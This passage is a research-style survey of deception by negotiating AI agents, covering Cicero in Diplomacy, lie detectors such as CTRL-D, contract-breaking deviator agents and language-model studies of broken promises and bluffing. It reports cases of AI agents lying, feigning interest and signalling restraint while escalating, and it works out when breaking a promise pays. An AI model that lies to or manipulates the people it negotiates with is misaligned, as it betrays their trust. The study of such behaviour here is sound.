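A lie helps a negotiator only while the listener believes it, so the value of lying to people depends on how often they detect the lies. When the negotiator is an AI agent, it also matters whether people know it is one, because they may then distrust even its true statements.

### Recognizing Cicero

Meta did not tell the players in its 2022 league that Cicero was in their games. Bakhtin and colleagues found no message in the 40 games that suggested a player thought Cicero was an AI. One player wondered in a chat after a game whether one of Cicero's accounts was a bot, but the other players did not realize that it was.

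Wongkamjan and colleagues warned the players in their 24 games that they would face a program, and asked them to guess which opponents it was playing. They report the results as an F-score, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the opponents labeled as Cicero that really are Cicero. Recall is the share of the Cicero opponents that the player labels correctly. The F-score is their harmonic mean:

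F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F-score is 1 for a perfect set of guesses and low if either precision or recall is low. If a player faces four copies of Cicero and two people, and labels three opponents as Cicero, two of them correctly, precision is 2/3, recall is 1/2, and the F-score is 0.57.

The players' average score for identifying Cicero rose from 0.58 after the first movement turn to 0.81 at the end of the game. Even people playing against Cicero for the first time reached 0.77. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that humans can reliably identify Cicero.

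That conclusion is too strong, because Cicero held most of the seats. In a game with three people, each of them faced four copies of Cicero and two humans. A player who tossed a coin for each opponent would have scored about 0.57, and one who labeled all six opponents as Cicero would have scored 0.80. These figures assume that the score measures how well players identified Cicero, not humans. The players may well have done more than label everyone as Cicero, since a precision and recall of 0.81 each would also give a score of 0.81. But the F-scores alone can't show that they did, because the study doesn't report precision and recall separately.

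The players were not very confident either. In a survey with 42 responses, 29 percent agreed that they could identify all the AIs, and 33 percent disagreed. The players doubted Cicero's messages more than messages from other people, and they lied to it more, which is better evidence that they could tell the difference.

### Why players doubted Cicero's messages

Players marked 14.4 percent of the messages they received from Cicero as lies, compared with 7.1 percent of those from other people. Yet Cicero broke its commitments less often per message than people did, according to the team's software. About 45 percent of survey responses agreed that the human players communicated transparently, and only 17 percent agreed that the AI players did.

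Prejudice against machines may explain part of this, since players who think an opponent is a program may read its messages less charitably. If so, they should also have doubted people whom they mistook for Cicero. The study doesn't test this, though it has the data to do so, because players recorded both their guesses about each opponent and their doubts about each message.

Cicero's messages may also have seemed false because some of them made little sense. Experts who rated its unfiltered messages for Bakhtin and colleagues found that about 13 percent did not fit the state of the game. Cicero's filters removed many such messages, but in a separate test they caught only 83 percent of the nonsense. A player who reads about a fleet that isn't there can't easily tell whether the message is an error or a lie. The form for incoming messages also offered only two choices, truth or lie, so players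 could not mark a message as a mistake.

The remaining possibility is that players noticed deceit that the software missed, such as false promises of alliance, but experts who reviewed messages from four of the games mostly disagreed with the players' suspicions. Of 1,868 messages that people had received, the players marked 289 as lies, and the experts judged only five of those to be lies. The experts found seven more lies among the 1,579 unsuspected messages. The players' suspicions were therefore nearly always wrong, although a suspected message was about four times as likely to be a lie as an unsuspected one.

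The experts could have missed some lies too. In Dharna and colleagues, Markus Zijlstra describes Cicero falsely claiming that it had not seen a message in time, a lie that would be hard to catch. But players often accepted that excuse, so it can't explain why they were so suspicious. Prejudice and confusing messages seem more likely to explain most of the extra distrust, though the study doesn't separate their effects.

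### How often players caught one another's lies

Messages between people are a better test of whether players can spot lies, because the senders also marked their own lies. People sent one another 2,276 messages. Senders marked 45 as lies and recipients marked 162, but they agreed on only five. The recipients caught 11 percent of the lies, and 3 percent of their accusations were right. Picking 162 messages at random would have caught about three lies, so the recipients did hardly better than guessing.

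The senders' marks are an imperfect standard, since experts often disagreed with them. A recipient might also have correctly suspected that a promise would fail while the sender still meant to keep it, which would count here as a false accusation.

People did somewhat better in an earlier set of games without any AI players. Peskov, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *It Takes Two to Lie*, collected 17,289 private messages from 12 games. Senders marked whether each message was a lie, and recipients marked whether they thought it was. Banerjee, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Superior Feedback Providers*, used the messages to and from the winner of one of these games. They calculated an F-score of 0.247 for the recipients' lie detection, compared with 0.093 for random guessing. The same calculation for the 24 games with Cicero gives about 0.05. Even at 0.247, the recipients either missed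 at least three-quarters of the lies or were wrong in at least three-quarters of their accusations.

In the games with Cicero, people doubted 11 percent of the lies they received from other people and 7 percent of the other messages, so lies were only about four percentage points more likely to be doubted. The liar faces a greater risk later, when the players reveal their orders and the victim can see which promises were false.

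### What this means for an honest machine

Players doubted 14.4 percent of Cicero's messages but 11 percent of the lies other people told them. The comparison includes only 45 lies, so the order could easily be different in another set of games. Still, if Cicero was about as reliable as its opponents, players gave it little credit for that.

This matters because an honest negotiator depends on being believed. In the earlier example, England's offer to support an attack on Sweden helps neither side if Germany suspects a trap and keeps its fleet at home. If players distrusted Cicero because its messages were confusing, a more coherent language model could largely solve the problem. Prejudice would be harder to overcome, because players would doubt the agent's true statements as much as lies until it had built a record of keeping its word.

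People also lied to Cicero more than they lied to one another. They marked 273 of their messages to Cicero as lies and 45 of their messages to other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues give these as 3.7 percent and 0.6 percent, but both figures are shares of all 7,395 messages that people sent. Since people wrote to Cicero more than twice as often as to one another, this exaggerates the difference. Dividing by the number of messages to each kind of recipient gives a fairer comparison:

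- **Lies to Cicero:** 273 / 5,151, or about 5.3 percent.
- **Lies to people:** 45 / 2,276, or about 2.0 percent.

By this measure, people lied to Cicero a little under three times as often, rather than six times.

The team suggests that players lied to Cicero because they believed it would not hold a grudge. They may also have felt less guilty about deceiving a program, or been readier to admit it. The software did not detect people breaking commitments to Cicero more often than to one another, so some of the difference may come from what players were willing to call a lie. Some may also come from lies about things other than moves, which the software couldn't check.

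People may therefore believe an honest agent less, and lie to it more, if it tells them it is a machine. Cicero avoided both problems in 2022 because Meta hid that it was a machine, but an agent that is supposed to be honest can hardly rely on that. It can still be skeptical of what people tell it, since honesty doesn't require trusting others. Cicero's planner already discounted promises that the sender would gain by breaking. To be believed, an honest agent could favor deals in which its partner can see from the board that the agent has little to gain by cheating.

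### Software that looks for offers too good to be true

If people are bad at spotting lies, software might help them. Much of the research on such software uses the messages that Peskov and colleagues collected. Senders marked only about 5 percent of these messages as lies. A program that labeled every message true would be right about 95 percent of the time but miss every lie, so researchers usually report precision, recall and F-scores instead of accuracy.

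In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan and colleagues use Cicero's planning software to find offers that would be dangerous to believe. Their method, called CTRL-D, works as follows:

1. A parser turns the message into a proposal. The proposer j asks the listener i to play the orders â_i and promises to play â_j.
2. Cicero's model of play supplies a_i, the orders the listener might have chosen without the proposal. The orders a_j are what the proposer might play instead of keeping the promise.
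3. Cicero's value function u estimates each player's future score under different combinations of these orders.
4. A small neural network takes three values calculated from these scores, together with a numerical representation of the message's wording, and predicts whether the message is a lie.

The team calls the three values bait, switch and edge:

- **Bait:** U_1 = u_i(â_i, â_j) − u_i(a_i, â_j). This is what the listener gains by accepting the proposal if the proposer keeps the promise.
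- **Switch:** U_2 = u_i(â_i, â_j) − u_i(â_i, a_j). This is what the listener loses if they accept and the proposer breaks the promise.
- **Edge:** U_3, the measure given earlier of what a proposer who plans to break the promise gains if the listener accepts.

In England's offer to support Germany into Sweden, the bait is how much more Germany gains by taking Sweden with English help than by following its own plan. The switch is how much Germany loses if England attacks the Skagerrak instead. The edge is how much more England gains from that attack when the German fleet has orders to move than when it stays put with support from Denmark. If all three values are high, Germany has good reason to be careful.

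The team tested the method on 1,000 messages from the human games, including 80 lies, and compared it with three alternatives. Two used the small, 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1. In the direct version, Llama received the board, the message and the orders that Cicero's planner predicted for the sender, and classified the message as deceptive or not. In the order-matching version, it flagged a message if at least as many of the predicted orders conflicted with the message as agreed with it. The third was an older neural network from Peskov and colleagues that uses the conversation and the balance of power between the players.

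| Method | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, direct judgment | 0.095 | 0.551 | 0.161 |
| Llama, order matching | 0.147 | 0.065 | 0.090 |
| Peskov and colleagues' network | 0.263 | 0.171 | 0.207 |
| CTRL-D | 0.950 | 0.238 | 0.380 |
| CTRL-D with hand-corrected proposals | 0.960 | 0.300 | 0.457 |

When Llama judged messages directly, it flagged 45.5 percent of them as deceptive. Only 9.5 percent of the flagged messages were deceptive, little better than the 8 percent expected from random flagging. Llama tended to treat any departure from the predicted orders as a sign of deceit, although players usually have several reasonable moves.

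CTRL-D flagged only 20 messages, 19 of which were lies, and missed the other 61 lies. Its precision was far higher than the human players', though 20 messages are too few to establish a figure of exactly 95 percent. In 41 of the missed lies, the parser found no proposal to evaluate, and the lies were about something other than moves. The team had hoped for high recall, so that players would be warned about any offer that might be deceptive, but the detector gives few warnings and is usually right.

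CTRL-D was less accurate on Meta's larger collection of games, where it flagged 1.4 percent of messages and human reviewers confirmed 72.7 percent of those flags. The reviewers compared the senders' promises with their final orders, so this figure measures how well CTRL-D predicts broken commitments, and some of the senders may have been sincere when they wrote.

None of the alternatives is the same network without Cicero's values, so it is hard to say how much those values contribute. The values also measure how tempting a betrayal would be, not whether the proposer plans one. In CTRL-D's one false alarm in the first test, Germany promised not to interfere with a Russian move into Galicia if Russia kept its Baltic fleet defending Sweden. Germany could have gained in the short term by betraying Russia, but it kept its promise. CTRL-D will sometimes wrongly flag other honest agents that could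 gain from a betrayal.

An honest agent would not gain much credibility from the lack of a warning either. Of the 980 messages that CTRL-D did not flag, 61 were lies, or about 6 percent, compared with 8 percent of all the messages in the test.

### Other attempts to detect lies from text

Banerjee and colleagues had GPT-3 pick out likely lies, asked a language model to criticize its choices, and then had GPT-4 revise them. With criticism from GPT-4, the final F-score was about 0.30, close to the 0.318 that Peskov and colleagues' network achieved on the same game. Criticism from three expert Diplomacy players helped less, even though the experts could see the orders the players finally submitted.

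In *PU-Lie*, Kuwar, Maurya and colleagues (2025) trained a much smaller detector that doesn't assume a message is truthful just because nobody marked it as a lie. It reached a macro F-score of 0.60, against 0.55 for the best of the six other models they tested. A macro F-score averages the score for finding lies with the score for finding truths. Since nearly all messages are true, a high score for truths is easy to get, so 0.60 is less impressive than it sounds. Peskov and colleagues' network, for example, had a macro score of 0.607 in the game that Banerjee and colleagues used, but scored about half that for lies alone.

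Giving a model the earlier conversation doesn't necessarily help it detect lies. *Looking Into The Past* (Clay, Jimenez-Ruiz and Madhyastha, 2026) tested whether Gemini 2.0 Flash could find deceptive messages in Avalon, a game in which some players have secret roles. When the model could read all the previous messages, its accuracy rose from 38 to 70 percent, mostly because it labeled more messages as truthful, and 82 percent of them were. Its balanced accuracy, which gives lies and truths equal weight, stayed at about 52 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

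All of these language models are well behind the best ones available in late 2026, so their results are weak evidence of how well a current model would do.

### Whether a warning would help during a game

No published study appears to have given Diplomacy players lie warnings during a live game. Wongkamjan and colleagues want to try this with CTRL-D, so that players pause before accepting a suspicious offer. In the closest test, by Gu and colleagues, players received Cicero's advice but no warnings about other players' lies.

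The results suggest that some players would ignore a warning, since the experienced ones rejected nearly all the advice. The novices were more receptive but still used their own judgment. At the start of a turn, 80 percent of their planned orders matched Cicero's suggestions, and by the end about 70 percent did. The advice could also be misleading. One player, as Italy, took Warsaw from Russia, and when Russia complained, the software suggested replying "I thought you were lying". The player ignored this, asked Turkey for support, and held Warsaw.

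A good test would show warnings on randomly chosen turns, as Gu and colleagues did with their advice, and check whether players rejected more false offers without also rejecting more honest ones. Rejecting honest offers is a concern with an agent such as Cicero, which people already doubt too readily. People in the 24 games received about 134 messages each, so a detector that flagged 1.4 percent of them would give a player roughly two warnings per game. Even so few could be worthwhile if one of them prevented a stab.

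Liars could adapt, however. CTRL-D needs a specific proposal to evaluate, so an agent could avoid detection by keeping its promises vague. Wongkamjan and colleagues also acknowledge that work on detecting deception may help future systems hide it. An agent with access to Cicero's value function could calculate the edge and lie only when it would gain the most.

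## Whether broken promises cost an agent future cooperation

The argument that honesty benefits an agent depends on how other players respond when they discover a broken promise. As Markus Zijlstra told Dharna and colleagues, each lie makes the other player less likely to trust the liar in future. Lying therefore benefits an agent if the immediate gain is larger than the loss from reduced future cooperation.

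### What cheap talk can convey

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) is the standard analysis of cheap talk. In their model, one player has information that another needs and sends a free message about it. The listener then chooses an action that affects them both. Crawford and Sobel showed that the message can be informative only if the players' interests are close enough, and that it has to become vaguer as their interests diverge.

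Suppose England knows how well Russia has defended itself, and Germany must decide how much of its army to send east. The best amount for Germany is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. England wants Germany to send b more than that, so that fewer German units face England. Each player's loss is the squared distance between what Germany sends and what that player wants.

If Germany believed any number that England gave, England would exaggerate. But England may still be able to say "low" or "high" truthfully. Let "low" mean any value below x. Germany responds to "low" by sending the average of those values, x/2, and to "high" by sending (1 + x)/2. England has no reason to lie if, when the true value is exactly x, the amount it wants is halfway between these responses:

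x + b = ½ [x/2 + (1 + x)/2], which gives x = ½ − 2b

If b is 0.1, "low" covers values below 0.3. If b is 0.25 or more, England would say "high" whatever the truth, and Germany would learn nothing.

Promises have a similar limit. England's offer to support a German attack on Sweden is believable if England would rather see Russia lose Sweden than attack the German fleet. If England would rather betray Germany, it would make the same offer, so Germany learns nothing from the offer. England may still keep its word if it expects to need Germany's help later.

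### When an alliance is worth more than a stab

Suppose a player can gain g supply centers by breaking a promise. With probability q, the ally punishes this by refusing to cooperate for the rest of the game. Cooperation is worth c centers per round, and after each round there is a probability d that the game continues. The expected loss is then q(dc + d²c + d³c + …), so a player who cares only about centers should keep the promise when

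g ≤ q·d·c/(1 − d)

The factor d/(1 − d) is the expected number of further rounds. If cooperation is worth 0.3 centers per round, the condition gives these thresholds:

| Chance of another round (d) | Chance of punishment (q) | Largest gain for which keeping the promise pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.7 centers |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.35 centers |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 centers |

A stab that wins two centers is a mistake in the first case and profitable in the other two.

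Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove more generally in *CoopEval* that players can sustain cooperation in a repeated game if they would all do better by cooperating than in some equilibrium of the one-round game, and if another round is likely enough. The proof uses grim trigger, a strategy in which everyone cooperates until someone deviates, after which all play the worse equilibrium from then on. But everyone always defecting can also be an equilibrium, so a long future makes honesty profitable only among players willing to reward it.

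The condition helps to explain why stabs tend to come late in Diplomacy. In a game with a known final turn, d is zero on that turn, so breaking a promise is worthwhile if it brings any gain. Players who expect this have less to lose by breaking promises on the turn before, and the same reasoning can apply to earlier turns. Even without a fixed end, a player close to 18 centers has more to gain from a stab because it could win the game. A weakened ally also has less power to retaliate.

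Anonymity also helps liars. If players recognize one another in later games, a player who betrays an ally on the final turn can still lose cooperation in those games. That could not happen in Cicero's league because it hid usernames. A believable excuse also helps a liar within a game because it lowers q. Cicero's planner ignored such long-term effects.

### Agents that keep, break and enforce contracts

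Kramár and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tested whether punishment can make honesty advantageous in Diplomacy. They let an agent trained to play without communication (no-press) make formal contracts covering the next turn.

The agents negotiated under one of two protocols. Under the Mutual Proposal protocol, any two agents entered a peace contract if both proposed it. The contract barred each from attacking the other's units, entering its centers or helping anyone else to do so. Each agent simulated the next turn with and without the contract, and proposed it if the contract improved its prospects.

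Under the Propose-Choose protocol, a contract specified every order that both agents would write. Each agent could offer one contract to each of the others, then had to choose a single contract from those it had offered or received. A deal required both agents to choose the same one, so an agent that made selfish offers risked losing its partner to someone else. To find offers that the other side might accept, the agents looked for contracts with a high value of

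(v_i − v_i⁰)(v_j − v_j⁰)

Here v_i and v_j are the two agents' estimated chances of winning under the contract, and v_i⁰ and v_j⁰ are their chances without it. This is the Nash bargaining solution, which favors balanced deals. For example, raising both agents' chances by three percentage points scores 0.0009, while raising one by five points and the other by one scores 0.0005.

Agents that always kept their contracts won up to 56 percent more often than silent agents under Mutual Proposal, and up to 2.49 times as often under Propose-Choose. Each mix of agents was tested over 10,000 games. The advantage grew as more of the seven players could negotiate. Since both kinds of agent chose moves in the same way, this is good evidence that reliable agreements can help an agent win.

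But the reliable agents did not react to broken contracts and were easy to exploit. Kramár and colleagues built a Simple Deviator, which made contracts and then chose its moves as if it had not. It won significantly more often than the reliable agents. A Conditional Deviator, which assumed that its partner would keep the contract and looked for the best response, won two to three times as often as the reliable agents.

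Kramár and colleagues then tested two responses to broken contracts. Binary Negotiators refused to make any more contracts with an agent that had broken one. This greatly reduced the Conditional Deviator's advantage and sometimes reversed it. Sanctioning Agents also tried to harm the offender for the rest of the game. When they outnumbered the deviators, each deviator won much less often than each Sanctioning Agent. Both kinds of defender continued to cooperate with agents that kept their contracts, so they retained the benefits of negotiation.

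The Conditional Deviator unwisely breaks a contract for even a tiny gain, so Kramár and colleagues designed a Learned Deviator. It keeps all its contracts until the immediate gain from breaking them is above one threshold and the other players' ability to retaliate is below another. From then on, it behaves like a Conditional Deviator. The team searched for the thresholds with which it won most often against six Sanctioning Agents, running more than 40,000 games for each setting.

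The best Learned Deviator kept 99.8 percent of its contracts under Mutual Proposal and 99.7 percent under Propose-Choose. When it broke one, it did so on average at turn 82 of a 101-turn game, or turn 93 of 110. It won about 53 percent of the games in which it broke a contract, partly because it waited for a strong position. Overall, it won only 1.7 percent more often than a Sanctioning Agent under Mutual Proposal and 1.0 percent more often under Propose-Choose. If every game has a single winner, a 1.7 percent advantage means winning about 14.5 percent of games instead of 14.3, or one extra win in roughly 400 games.

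Punishment therefore made it best for a selfish agent to be almost, but not completely, reliable. However, the setting favored honesty because agents could always tell whether someone had broken a contract, and nobody could make excuses or vague promises. With ordinary language, q would be lower.

### What punishment costs the punisher

A Sanctioning Agent i chooses moves that give a high value of

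V_i − αV_j

where V_i is its own estimated chance of winning, V_j is the offender's, and α is set to 1. It would therefore lower its own chance from 15 to 12 percent in order to reduce the offender's from 20 to 15. The other five players would share the eight points that the two of them had lost, without having punished anyone. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), which studies language models in games with sanctions, calls this a second-order dilemma, because enforcement can increase cooperation but costs the enforcer.

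Kramár and colleagues found that a population of Sanctioning Agents is only close to an equilibrium. When many agents break contracts, punishing them does more harm to the punisher's own results, and an agent can do better by leaving the punishment to others. It may also start breaking contracts itself. Bachrach and Kramár (2022), in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, warn that this can gradually erode cooperation and suggest that repeated games or a reputation system may be needed to prevent it.

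Breaking a promise has consequences only if some agent is willing to retaliate. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, wrote in The Conversation in 2022 that honesty works surprisingly well in Diplomacy, "but not if your opponents know you will never betray them". Walsh overstated how reliably Cicero kept its agreements, but the agents that kept contracts and never retaliated did have this weakness. The Sanctioning Agents avoided it without breaking a contract, since an honest agent can still threaten others if it hasn't promised not to attack them.

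### Threats and two kinds of reputation

A promise commits the speaker to act if the listener cooperates, while a threat does so if the listener refuses. If England threatens to attack Denmark unless Germany leaves Norway, and Germany leaves, nobody finds out whether England was bluffing. A liar who makes threats is therefore less likely to be punished than one who makes promises.

Suppose the target refuses with probability r, and a bluffer who then backs down faces the same loss of cooperation as before. Bluffing pays on average when

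(1 − r)·g > r·q·d·c/(1 − d)

When d is 0.9, q is 1 and c is 0.3, a bluff that the target refuses half the time must gain more than 2.7 centers to be worthwhile. If the target refuses only a quarter of the time, it only needs to gain more than 0.9 centers.

Bluffers may also lose credibility. Anne Sartori's *The Might of the Pen* (2002) models diplomacy between states as cheap talk in an infinitely repeated game, with different issues at stake over time. In this theory, a state caught bluffing is less able to communicate in the near future and less likely to get what it wants. States therefore have a reason to give way on minor issues without making a threat, so that others will believe their threats to fight over important ones.

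A reputation for honesty is different from a reputation for resolve, or willingness to fight. Suppose Germany cares little about Belgium and a great deal about Denmark. If it quietly lets England take Belgium, it may look less resolute but no less honest. If it threatens war over Belgium and then backs down, it damages both reputations. Germany can protect its reputation for honesty just by not making empty threats, even if it may have to fight for Belgium to look resolute.

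The main objection is that observers may not draw these conclusions from past behavior. Mercer, in *Reputation and international politics*, studied crises before the First World War and concluded that a nation's reputation is not worth fighting for. Mercer's explanation, drawn from social psychology, is that people tend to attribute behavior they dislike to character and behavior they like to circumstances. If Germany backs down, England is pleased and may decide Germany had no choice this time, so Germany doesn't gain a reputation for weakness.

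Mercer's argument is a stronger objection to fighting for a reputation for resolve than to keeping promises. The victim of a stab dislikes what happened, so on Mercer's account they are likely to blame the attacker's character. Later research also gives reputation more importance than Mercer did. *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) argues that studies of decisions during crises miss the effect of reputation on whether disputes begin, and finds that a state's past actions are closely connected to later disputes. *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, a review of several newer books, reports progress toward a consensus that reputation matters under some conditions. But this evidence is mostly about how states acted, so it only indirectly supports Sartori's claim about whether they told the truth.

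Being believed doesn't always help, either. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival powers in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Each turn, a model declared an intention and separately chose an action, which did not have to match. The models sometimes signaled restraint while preparing to escalate. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance, and conflicts accelerated when the models found each other credible. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, so even truthful threats were of little use.

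Deadlines also strongly affected which models won in Payne's games. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but 75 percent of those with a deadline, while Claude's win rate fell from 100 percent in open-ended games to 33 percent with a deadline. Each figure covers only a handful of games and measures success, not honesty. Still, the size of these reversals is a reason not to assume that a model tested in games with a known end would behave the same way in an open-ended relationship.

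### Whether language models become more honest when they meet again

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether agents that break promises lose future cooperation, using GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. Groups of five agents played one of six games for ten rounds. In each round, an agent privately wrote its plan, announced a move to the others and then chose its actual move. Afterwards, it saw what everyone had done and gave each of the others a trust score from 1 to 5, which it could consult in the next round.

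One of the games was the Diner's Dilemma, in which the agents split a restaurant bill equally. Each agent does better by ordering the expensive meal, but they earn 3 points each if everyone orders the cheap meal and only 2 if everyone orders the expensive one. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, one agent has to make a sacrifice or everyone loses. In the public goods game, agents gain by keeping their tokens while others contribute to a shared pool, and in the weakest-link game, everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group.

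In groups made up of a single model, the share of announcements that agents broke changed as follows:

| Model and game | First round | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, Diner's Dilemma | 100% | 6%, then 12–28% |
| Claude, public goods | 97–100% | 8% |
| GPT, public goods | 97–100% | 1% |
| Llama, weakest link | 72% | 10% |
| GPT, Diner's Dilemma | 90–100% | 90–100% |
| GPT, Volunteer's Dilemma | 10% | 33–38% |

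Honesty rose in some games but not in others. Shi and colleagues suggest that GPT learned to exploit other agents' willingness to volunteer. In the conditions with the most broken announcements, more than 90 percent of the breaches were already in the agents' private plans, so most of them look like lies rather than changes of mind. But the model generates these plans as text, and they may not reflect what determined its move.

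Greater honesty did not necessarily make the agents better off. When one Claude agent played the Diner's Dilemma with four GPT agents, both models began by announcing the cheap meal and ordering the expensive one about 90 percent of the time. By the fourth round, they truthfully announced that they would order the expensive meal. Their trust scores rose from about 1.3 to 4, but they cooperated no more than before and still earned 2 points per round.

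A trusting agent did much worse. One Llama agent among four GPT agents averaged 0.82 points per round while they averaged 2.37, and among four Claude agents it averaged 0.02 to their 2.62. Llama tended to order the cheap meal when the others announced that they would, but they then ordered the expensive one. The gap lasted all ten rounds and was wider when Llama announced last, after hearing everyone else. Llama could see every broken announcement but apparently did not use that record to protect itself.

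Tewolde and colleagues compared repeated play against the same partner to play under a reputation system, in which partners changed every round but agents could see their new partner's past moves. Six language models played four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, with an 80 percent chance of another round. On a scale from 0 percent (the payoff when everyone defects) to 100 percent (the payoff when everyone cooperates), the models averaged 7 percent in single games and 59 percent in repeated games with the same partner. With changing partners, they averaged only 32 percent, or 23 percent if they could also see the records of their partner's previous partners.

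The agents made no promises, so these results are about cooperation, not honesty. Under the reputation system, models defected 80 to 100 percent of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. But they also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history, so an agent that could drop its identity and start again would have lost nothing by doing so.

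Cooperating was advantageous when agents kept the same partners. Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which higher-scoring models gradually replaced lower-scoring ones, and the payoff under repetition rose from 59 to 99 percent of the cooperative level. This is consistent with the incentives to keep a promise in their prisoner's dilemma, where defecting gains 1 point immediately but loses 1 point in each later round. Cooperating therefore scores at least as well on average whenever the chance of another round is at least one half. In the original mix of models, contracts that imposed payments for particular moves reached 80 percent, compared with 59 percent under repetition, because they gave partners an immediate reason to cooperate.

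In *PieArena* (2026), language models negotiate over how to divide a deal's value. Across 3,270 negotiations, an advantage of one standard deviation in reputation was associated with a share about 1.8 percentage points smaller, while lying more often than the other side by one standard deviation was associated with a share about 1.9 points larger. This suggests that other models' approval does little by itself to improve an agent's result. It doesn't show that a good reputation is harmful, since an agent that concedes more may earn a better one.

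Agents may also identify an untrustworthy partner without acting on it. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five language-model agents negotiated a series of projects, each with five issues to settle. An agreement needed four of the five votes. One agent had the secret goal of making the talks fail and had to disguise its obstruction as ordinary bargaining. After each project, the agents updated private trust scores for one another, and they carried only these scores forward.

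The agents identified the saboteur within a few projects. Their trust scores alone did not significantly increase the number of agreements, but the agreement rate rose by up to 23 percentage points when the researchers also told the agents how to use the scores. In the condition for keeping promises, q is the chance that a breach leads to punishment, so detecting a breach does little to raise q unless the agents then treat the liar differently.

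Experiments that let agents pay to punish one another show the same weakness. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the option to punish raised people's contributions to a shared pool by about twelve tokens in the final round, but lowered language-model agents' contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, depending on the size of the model. The punishment an agent received in one round was almost uncorrelated with the punishment it gave in the next, so the agents did not seem to retaliate.

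Penalties can sustain cooperation if researchers make them large enough. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) gave agents fixed strategies, such as defecting or punishing defectors, and let successful strategies spread. When the language model chose the size of the penalties, it set them too low, and defectors took over by the second iteration. When the researchers set larger penalties in advance, the whole population came to cooperate and punish defectors. These agents punished accurately because they were instructed to, but an honest negotiator among ordinary language models may have to do most of the punishing itself.

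## Whether bluffing earns language models better deals

Diplomacy players reveal their orders every turn, so other players soon discover a broken promise. Lies in price bargaining are usually about private facts that the other side may never learn, such as how much a buyer would pay, what other offers a seller has, or how quickly a supplier can deliver.

Suppose a buyer values an item at $100 and the seller's cost is $60. Both gain from any price in between, and an obvious compromise is the midpoint:

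p = (v_B + v_S)/2

A buyer's reservation price is the most it would pay, and a seller's is the least it would accept. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) explains that in simple haggling, the Nash bargaining solution sets the price halfway between the two. The contract-making Diplomacy agents used the same solution to find balanced deals. If the buyer's reservation price is $100, the seller's is $60, and both are honest, the price is $80 and each gains $20. If the buyer instead claims to value the item at only $75 and the seller believes it, the price falls to $67.50, so the buyer gains $32.50 and the seller $7.50.

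The same bluff fails if the seller's cost is $80. Honest bargaining would have led to a price of $90 and a gain of $10 each, but the seller will not sell below cost to someone who claims to value the item at $75. The buyer can rescue the deal by offering more, but this reveals that the claim was false. If these are the only two possible costs and the buyer never backs down, the bluff earns the buyer more on average than honesty when the chance of the lower cost is above 10/22.5, or about 44 percent.

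A bluff can also pay while destroying many deals. Let the seller's cost be equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and let the seller state it honestly. A buyer who claims a value of b then gains on average

b − 0.0075b²

An honest claim of $100 closes every deal and gains the buyer $25 on average. The buyer's best claim is about $67, which loses a third of the deals but raises the buyer's average gain to about $33. The seller's average gain falls from $25 to $11. The buyer's average gain per completed deal doubles from $25 to $50, partly because the bluff loses the deals that would have earned the buyer least. An experiment that counted only completed deals would therefore greatly exaggerate the benefit of bluffing. These figures leave out any business the buyer loses later if the seller discovers the lie.

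### Early bluffers

In an early experiment at Facebook in 2017, a team led by Mike Lewis, who later worked on Cicero, trained agents to divide a set of items with a partner who valued them differently. According to Park and colleagues, the agents learned to feign interest in items they did not want so that they could later pretend to compromise by conceding them. An agent loses nothing by giving up a hat it does not want, but a partner who thinks this is a sacrifice may give up something valuable in return.

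The team wrote that the agents had "learnt to deceive without any explicit human design". Unlike Cicero, these agents practiced the conversation and received rewards for the items they obtained, so their training could directly reward a false statement.

Bianchi and colleagues tested a bluff in NegotiationArena, a set of bargaining games for language models that they released in 2024. When they told an agent to act desperate, its payoff against a standard GPT-4 opponent rose by about 20 percent. The gain is surprising because a negotiator who really is desperate has poor alternatives and should expect worse terms. GPT-4 may have responded to an apparent need for help that a more hard-headed opponent would have exploited.

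### Warm and ruthless agents

In February 2025, MIT researchers ran a much larger test, with about 120,000 negotiations between agents designed by 253 entrants (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025, *Advancing AI Negotiations*). All the agents used GPT-4o-mini and differed only in their written instructions. They bargained over the price of a chair, a rental contract and the terms of a job. The researchers had GPT-4.5 rate how strongly each agent's instructions emphasized warmth and how strongly they emphasized dominance, defined as assertiveness and a focus on the agent's own interests.

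Warm agents closed more deals but took less from each one. In the rental and job negotiations, the extra deals more than made up for the worse terms, so warm agents earned more overall. Dominant agents took more from each completed deal, but they and their partners created less value together.

Agents seem to have lost more deals by being cold than by being assertive. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal", which was instructed that only winning mattered. Other agents often walked away from it, so it struggled to earn much. "Therapist 2.0" did well by building rapport and then using what it had learned to get "every drop of value" from the deal. In Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, suggests that warmth may matter less when the other side has very poor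 alternatives and has to keep negotiating.

The researchers did not measure deception, and neither warmth nor dominance is a good substitute for it, because an assertive agent can make truthful demands and a friendly one can lie. Therapist 2.0, for example, used warmth to extract value. The competition therefore shows that tough bargaining can lose deals, but it does not show whether lying loses them too.

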